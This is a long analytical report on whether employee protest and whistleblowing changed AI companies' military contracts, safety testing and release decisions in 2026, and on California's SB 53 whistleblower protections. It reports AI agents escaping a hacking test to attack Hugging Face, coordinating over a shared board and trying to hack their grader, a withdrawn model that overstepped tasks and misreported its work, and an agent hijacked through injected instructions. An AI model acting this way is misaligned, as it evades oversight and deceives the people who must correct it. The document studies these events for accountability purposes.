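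OpenAI's change to the contract wording is the best evidence since 2018 that protest can change what a company lets a customer do. The change took four days and, unlike OpenAI's concession over exit papers, concerned how the technology is used. But staff, customers and the press all objected at once, and cancelled subscriptions cost a company money immediately, so it is unclear how much the staff protest contributed. OpenAI has also published only part of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new wording limits the customer.

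Google moved more slowly. In March some of its employees, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that this added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. Some were already reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they worried it might do so again. The Maven protest was therefore still affecting the Pentagon's behaviour more than a year after Google deleted the pledge.

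During the delay, Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. He sent it to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner says they never did. Senior managers had assured him that Google would not sign an agreement allowing any lawful use.

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the request openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The employees argued that Google could not check what the military did with its models on a classified network, so no contract term would be enough. News of the signed agreement came out at about that time. Turner learned of it late at night from a Signal group, because Google had not announced it to staff.

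Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google's terms seemed more permissive than OpenAI's, with the caution that OpenAI had published less of its contract. The three companies' positions, from their own statements and press reports, were roughly these:

| Company | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Excluded | Excluded if fully autonomous, for now | Refused to remove them for these two uses |
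| OpenAI (as revised) | Explicit ban | Cloud use only; OpenAI says humans stay responsible for force | OpenAI runs its own filters |
| Google | "Should not be used for" it | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

Common Dreams, citing The Information, reports that Google also has no right to veto lawful military decisions. Legal experts told Nolan that the "should not" wording does not bind the Pentagon.

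By May, seven companies had accepted "any lawful use" for classified work, so the Pentagon's standard spread through the industry. This resembles a norm cascade in that Google's defenders could point out that its rivals had signed. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, however, states mostly follow because they care about their standing, whereas these companies had also watched the government punish the company that refused.

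A narrower norm, based on Anthropic's two exceptions, does seem to survive. OpenAI insisted that it had protected both exceptions, Google included wording on both, and the Pentagon denied wanting either use. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, such statements are evidence of a norm, because people who recognised none would not bother to make them. The statements don't show that the norm restrains anyone, and hardly anyone could check whether it does on classified networks.

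### Resignations after the agreement

Turner resigned in June and published his account in July. Sofia Liguori, the organiser at DeepMind's London office, left in October. Her research was on routing power through electrical grids. In a farewell letter titled "Stay Human", she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would have a net positive effect on society.

Liguori thought staff should have gone on strike. After Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, which HR NEWS calls a personal "sick-out". She said most of her colleagues seemed to support Anthropic's two limits, but military work in general was "a much more debated topic", and many accepted that Western countries had to defend themselves against Russia and China. A strike over the two limits might therefore have attracted many more people than one over all military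 contracts. DeepMind staff voted in May to seek union recognition, partly over this work, but they have not gone on strike.

Turner had considered strikes and mass resignations and decided that neither would persuade Google. He thought a few people Google could not replace would have more influence than 100 engineers, so he concentrated on Dean, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. As far as Turner could tell, Dean never threatened to leave over it. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

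Google has therefore not faced either threat. Letters and scattered resignations failed to stop the deal in 2026, but this does not show that staff had no power to stop it.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

In early March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. By October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Project Maven. Google had left Maven because its staff objected, whereas the Pentagon removed Anthropic because the company's executives would not drop two limits.

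Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority still thought the designation was justified because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

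The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they applied different laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that the second law, unlike the first, did not require malice. The dissenting judge thought the second law required it too. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing lives if a model refused to cooperate in combat, based on evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

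Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

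The designation did not ruin Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November at a very high valuation. A smaller company, or one more dependent on government work, might have had more trouble surviving it. Google executives deciding in April could not have known how Anthropic would fare.

### The case for the new policy

Google's executives may have been right to change the policy. Hassabis argues that companies need to work with governments so that democracies keep their lead over authoritarian rivals. OpenAI says AI will create new dangers and the people defending the United States should have the best tools. Anthropic agrees with much of this. Russia has invaded Ukraine since 2018, and a blanket refusal to work on weapons would now mean refusing to help a democracy under attack.

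The objection that AI staff have no mandate is also stronger for military work, because the customer is an elected government. Amodei himself wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. If Americans want to ban the government from analysing purchased data, Congress can pass a law that applies to every supplier. A company's contract covers only its own product, and the Pentagon can switch to another supplier, as it did when Google left Maven.

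These arguments seem strong enough to justify dropping the broad pledge of 2018, but they are weaker as a defence of what Google signed in 2026. A supplier that declines to sell a service does not overrule the government, which can still buy it elsewhere. Turner argues that Google could have helped democracies while insisting on binding limits, or at least lobbied Congress for them. An executive who says the company has more influence by taking part needs to show some result of that influence. It is hard to find one in terms that give Google no veto and require it to adjust its own safeguards.

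### Why Google reversed itself

The market and the political situation had both changed by 2026. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without much fear of punishment. By April 2026 it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and its main rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner adds that Google held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. These pressures explain the April agreement well, but not the end of the pledge, which Google deleted a year before the Pentagon threatened anyone. Worries about China and a growing market for military AI could explain that deletion.

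Staff also had less leverage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry, and that managers hoped AI would replace some engineers. She said Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. About a thousand people eventually signed the 2026 letter, a quarter of the number who signed in 2018, although Google had grown a great deal since then. One DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know the letter existed.

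Weaker leverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, before the industry's large layoffs, and OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract in 2026, after them. Unlike Google, OpenAI faced a public boycott of its best-known product. Google staff may have needed support from customers more than a better labour market.

The pledge probably failed in 2025 mainly because it was a statement on Google's own website, which the company could change without the consent of any customer, regulator or employee. A contract would have been harder to alter, but the ban on military use in DeepMind's 2014 contract with Google did not last either. A limit can survive a change in the company's interests only if somebody outside its management has both the right and a reason to enforce it. Nobody is yet in that position for Anthropic's two limits, and its executives could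 still drop them to settle with the Pentagon.

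## What changed in safety testing and model release

Changes in safety testing are harder to trace than changes in contracts. Anyone who obtains two versions of a contract can compare them, but usually only the company knows how long it tested its last model and which tests it skipped. Changes in testing are also harder to credit to one employee, because accidents, competitors and governments influence the same decisions.

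### How to judge whether a disclosure caused a change

To judge a disclosure's effect, it helps to know what the person revealed, what the company then did and how soon, whether that work had already started, and what else could explain the change. A quick response is weak evidence by itself, because AI companies announce safety measures so often. If a company announced them at random, once every three weeks on average, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one announcement in the two weeks after any given resignation, even if the resignation had no effect.

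Knowing whether the company had already started the change before the disclosure is more informative. A disclosure can't cause a plan that already existed, though it may stop the company from dropping it. Some other explanations for a change are compatible with the whistleblower having had an effect. If a whistleblower writes to a regulator and the regulator's questions lead the company to change, the whistleblower deserves part of the credit.

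| Disclosure | What the company then did | How soon | Already under way? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones on Microsoft's image generator, early 2024 | Updated some safety features, kept the product on sale | Unclear | Unclear | Little that is independent of the complaint |
| Jan Leike on computing power for safety at OpenAI, May 2024 | Repeated its 20% pledge, gave a government institute early access to its next model | Months | The pledge was | Government interest in testing |
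| Anonymous staff on shortened testing at OpenAI, April 2025 | No publicly known return to longer tests | – | – | – |
| Two OpenAI employees on poor monitoring, months before July 2026 | Refused at first, then introduced a new monitoring system | Months | Unclear | The Hugging Face attack |
| Jacob Coxon on the race between AI companies, September 2026 | Anthropic called for a slower pace and promised access for evaluators; OpenAI matched the promise | Four days | Largely | The Hugging Face attack, faster AI progress, planned share sales |

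Only Jones's disclosure was followed by a product change that had no other obvious explanation, and that change was small. OpenAI responded to Leike mostly by repeating an earlier promise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed that at least 20% of the company's computing power would go to safety. But the original promise was to Leike's own team, and a company-wide share for "safety" is easier to meet because managers can decide what counts.

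### AIWI's six successes out of six

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22 of them in 2026, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It reports some change at the company in all six named cases, but gives no such figure for the anonymous cases.

Six successes out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists and researchers are more likely to write about a whistleblower if something happened afterwards. Suppose 100 people make disclosures and 20 of them bring about a change. If journalists and researchers document 60% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, the record will contain 12 successes and 4 failures, which is a success rate of 75% instead of the real 20%. Six cases drawn at the 75% rate would all be successes about 18% of the time, compared with about once in 15,600 attempts at the 20% rate.

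AIWI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing the outcomes of all the cases it reviewed. If the six were the only successes among 70, the rate would be about 9%. That figure would still leave out complaints that never became public, because AIWI worked from public sources.

AIWI also counts many different things as change. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents, and her testimony influenced European and British laws on online platforms. Lukasz Krupski reported dangers at Tesla, and AIWI says his reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. The other cases, apart from Jones's, concerned a censored search engine, a research paper and an exit agreement. These may all be worthwhile results, but an AI researcher can learn little from them about whether a complaint would get a language model tested for longer. AIWI acknowledges that nobody knows how directly Daniel Kokotajlo's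 case influenced later legislation, and that AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

Jones's case is the closest to model safety. At Microsoft, he found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Like the other five, he complained internally first. He then went to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and to the US Senate. AIWI credits him with prompting updates to the product's safety features and a public acknowledgement from OpenAI.

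His evidence was unusually easy to check because anyone with access to the tool could type in a request and look at the result. Like OpenAI with its exit papers, Microsoft made the part of the change that was least disruptive to it, which was to block more requests while keeping the product on the market.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its most important models from months to days. According to AIWI, they said testers once had six months to test a model and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. They also said OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

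If this was right, the shorter schedule made the tests less reliable. A test that lasts a few days will probably miss an ability that took two months to find, and a company that trains a model further after testing it can't be sure that the results still hold.

OpenAI later worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to the product and attacked it again after its release that July. CAISI found two new security flaws. In about half of its attempts, it could take control of the computers the agent was using by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. This shows that outside testing works, as OpenAI says, but also that OpenAI's own testing had missed a serious fault in a product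 people were already using.

OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year by then, so the April reports did not start the collaboration. The collaboration also does not show how many days OpenAI's own testers had at that point. When two employees complained in 2026 about poor monitoring during tests, executives still put the launch schedule first, the same pressure the 2025 insiders had described. The 2025 reports may have prevented even deeper cuts, but there is no public sign that they restored the time the testers had lost.

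### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. They were apparently trying to raise their score, and also breached Modal Labs, another technology company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

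The agents had worked as a group. Amodei later wrote that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the agents tried to hack the system grading them. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed this only after the attack.

Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. By the end of July he was saying on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The attack achieved within days what the two employees' warnings about monitoring had not achieved in months. The victim, rather than a whistleblower, first made the attack public.

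The attack also led other companies to look for similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in August. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

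OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine what had happened. They first got two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The public still learned far more from the investigation than it would have from an OpenAI statement alone, but the investigation was no substitute for a full audit.

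OpenAI says it has since introduced a system that catches misbehaving agents faster, required engineers to use stronger safeguards during tests, and begun to share more about such cases (The Free Press Journal, October). These changes come closer to what the two employees had wanted than any others OpenAI made in 2026. The attack is enough to explain the changes, though the company may have acted faster because some of its staff already knew what was wrong.

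### Who prompted Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the call. Six days before Coxon's post, Fortune (2026) had quoted an Anthropic blog post saying the company would "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would help coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed some work by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called these temporary changes a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

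Anthropic had suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development even before the attack on Hugging Face (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and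 then coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Before that step, Anthropic had been building its three-tier system of outside evaluators since 2025, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Coxon probably influenced the essay's timing and certainly gave it a larger audience, but Anthropic would probably have spoken up without him.

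The evidence that the July staff statement had an effect is slightly stronger. Anthropic named it in a blog post as the effort the company meant to contribute to. But Amodei had signed the statement himself, so it can't show that staff persuaded a reluctant chief executive.

Self-interest is another possible explanation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing, while others thought pacing was far from enough. He also argues that the United States now had less to lose from a slowdown, because Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of their Chinese competitors.

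### What the other executives promised

Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the pace, which he said had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He called access for evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too, a promise that anyone could later check. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but neither he nor Elon Musk made a promise of that kind. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

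In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei offers an explanation of why rivals copy each other's safety measures. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Wiblin's case for speaking out depends on the premise that companies fear losing recruits, and this is an executive's testimony in support of it. But the account flatters Anthropic, and it describes people choosing between job offers, who don't have to criticise anyone in public.

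On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

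Staff may have contributed to the accord indirectly. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or regulation in the week of Coxon's resignation, The Irish Times reported, and the White House acted less than three weeks later. But in those weeks the press also reported that OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian health system and the websites of American government agencies, which would have worried officials in Washington even if Coxon had not resigned.

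### A cancelled model

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor. But it did worse in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

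This is the strongest example of a safety test changing a release, and it required no whistleblowing. Researchers ran the tests and reported the results inside the company, and managers acted on them. The case supports the companies' view that internal channels can work even when the remedy is expensive.

It is unclear whether managers would have done the same a year earlier. By late September OpenAI was facing questions about its agents almost every week, so releasing a model it knew was more deceptive would have been reckless even on commercial grounds. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing its older models' scores on the same two evaluations. If it released older models that scored as badly, its standards have probably risen.

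OpenAI made a different choice about GPT-6 Astra, releasing it although the company's own documentation says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Overseers can read a model's written reasoning to notice when it plans something harmful. Koch and colleagues point out that the release came two days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he had been working with its executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible.

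The effect on customers may explain why the two decisions differed. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product, so safety and sales staff both have reason to hold it back. But customers may still be well served by a model whose reasoning is hard to read. Staff objections seem to have had less effect when the safety problem did not make the product worse.

### A delayed training run

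On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to better protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

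Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when the extra work is finished. *Same Song, New Ticker* still argues that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

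The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably so small because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and competitors don't wait. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and the group favours a much longer pause. However, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to postpone those capabilities by a month.

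Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Better security might also be worth having even if it doesn't delay anything.

There is no public evidence that staff pressure caused the delay. Anthropic had also held back a model before the events of that autumn. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and lost much of its lead as a result. Anthropic therefore seems to delay some releases for its own reasons.

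### Promises that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic no longer has a rule that would require such a delay. In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, it removed its safety framework's commitment to pause unilaterally. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision as one of its reasons for calling Anthropic unsafe.

Anthropic had weakened its safety framework before. In September 2023 it promised to define the safety level called ASL-4 by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. It had dropped that promise by May 2025, when it released Claude 4 Opus with ASL-3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current framework set out the abilities that would trigger ASL-4, but not the detailed warning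 signs Anthropic had also promised to define. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended this flexibility by comparing early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases unfinished and improves as it learns. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop, and that AI development would continue in the meantime. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

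That is a good argument for changing a test that turned out to be useless. It is a weaker argument for changing a commitment to stop, which is only worth having if it holds when stopping becomes inconvenient. Anthropic can fairly say that pausing alone might have handed the lead to a less careful rival, but that was just as true when it made the commitment.

### Which promises the companies have kept

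Some of these changes are statements that set no rules. Others are policies, which the company can revise. Changes in practice are more reliable, especially if an outsider has checked them.

| Change | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' support for a slower pace | Statement | No binding limit attached |
| White House accord | Statement | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic have named evaluators |
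| Anthropic's safety framework | Revisable policy | No unilateral commitment to pause since February |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Revisable policy | An experiment; Anthropic decides which research is exempt |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Practice, checked by outsiders | METR staff there since October |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Practice, partly open to outsiders | Four pilots, narrower than promised |
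| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Practice, partly checked | Outsiders found flaws but have not verified the repairs |
| Microsoft's image safeguards | Practice that users can test | Updated; the product stayed on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Practice, reported by OpenAI | Not released in October as planned; the tests were internal |
| Anthropic's training delay | Practice, reported by Anthropic | Due to last until January at least |

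Anthropic has largely kept its promise on evaluators. It said they need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish, and METR's terms go a long way towards meeting these conditions, although models' architecture remains off limits. METR has also published an estimate that outsiders could hardly have worked out for themselves. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

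OpenAI has kept only part of the same promise. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

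Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

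Outsiders have so far been better able to confirm faults than improvements. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review that summer. According to the article, OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. Anthropic's delay will be easier to check, because METR's staff already work inside the company and could report in January whether Anthropic had really delayed pretraining and what it did with the time.

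## Whether legal protection turns disclosures into lasting change

California's SB 53 still lets a large developer weaken its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it makes the change, it must follow its existing framework, so staff can now report a broken safety promise as a breach of law, which they could not do in 2024.

A law can strengthen a disclosure by stopping the employer from punishing the person who made it, and by giving a public body the power or duty to act on it. Protection from punishment mainly affects how many people come forward, while the public body's response has more effect on whether the company changes how it tests its models.

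### Dangers that break no law

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in American private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which Congress has covered particular groups, such as railway workers and food processors, and states and courts have added their own rules. Most of these rules protect people who report a breach of law. That works for fraud, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff are not illegal, as the right-to-warn signatories complained in 2024.

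In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, so an employee who confidentially gave the results to a government agency might have had no claim if the company fired her.

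She might also have faced a lawsuit. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals a secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity.

### What studies of other industries measured

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for lessons for AI in 30 whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They picked the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, and usually spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases; the figure is a range because the record was sometimes unclear. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside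 the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider.

All 30 cases were famous, and in each one the whistleblower succeeded in exposing the wrongdoing. Even a representative sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the retaliation figure. Because the sample includes no failures, Beri and Baker also can't show whether protection makes success more likely.

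In at least 53% of their cases, the organisation later faced another whistleblower. This could mean that the first disclosure led to no reform, but the median organisation had about 38,000 employees and was large enough to have several unrelated scandals.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined a larger sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. These figures suggest that insiders find things regulators miss, and that employers often punish them for speaking up. They do not show whether the companies behaved better afterwards.

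Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which made losing a job less costly. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a collection of cases, because the workers did not choose the benefits. It supports protecting whistleblowers, but unemployment benefits would mean little to a researcher with millions of dollars in equity.

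Of these four studies, only Jaron Wilde's (2017) measured later conduct. Wilde compared companies whose employees had complained to the US government of retaliation for reporting financial wrongdoing with similar companies. After the complaints, the accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than the others. Some might have improved anyway, since employees are most likely to complain when a company is at its worst. Still, this is the best evidence that whistleblowing can change a company's conduct for years, and it goes further than Stubben and Welch's hotline study, which relied on lawsuits and fines.

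It is unclear how far Wilde's result applies to AI. Listed companies publish yearly accounts under common rules, auditors check them, and the SEC can punish companies whose accounts are false. AI companies choose most of their own safety tests and how to report the results. If the companies Wilde studied improved because they feared the SEC, a law protecting AI staff might lead to more disclosures but little change unless AI companies faced a comparable regulator.

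### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists.

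The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a model that advised a terrorist on conventional explosives, no matter how many people this endangered.

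The Hugging Face attack shows how high the threshold is. An OpenAI employee who predicted exactly what happened would have foreseen agents escaping control, but would also have needed reason to think that such an incident could cause mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. That would have been hard to show from a prediction of the actual attack alone.

SB 53 protects covered employees who take a concern to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators, so an Anthropic employee who tells METR about a skipped test relies on the company's encouragement to share information. The same gap could matter to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Even if California law governed their contracts, SB 53 would probably not protect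 their messages to outside researchers, though it might protect concerns they raised with managers.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows which employees the law covers. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. Employees who aren't covered can still use California's general whistleblower law, which lets any employee report a breach of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 made that law much more useful by creating new duties whose breach employees can report, including companies' duties to follow their frameworks and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in safety tests.

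SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. This partly provides the board access that AIWI found missing from OpenAI's policy. But LawAI noticed that covered employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, while the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

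### Proving retaliation

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove.

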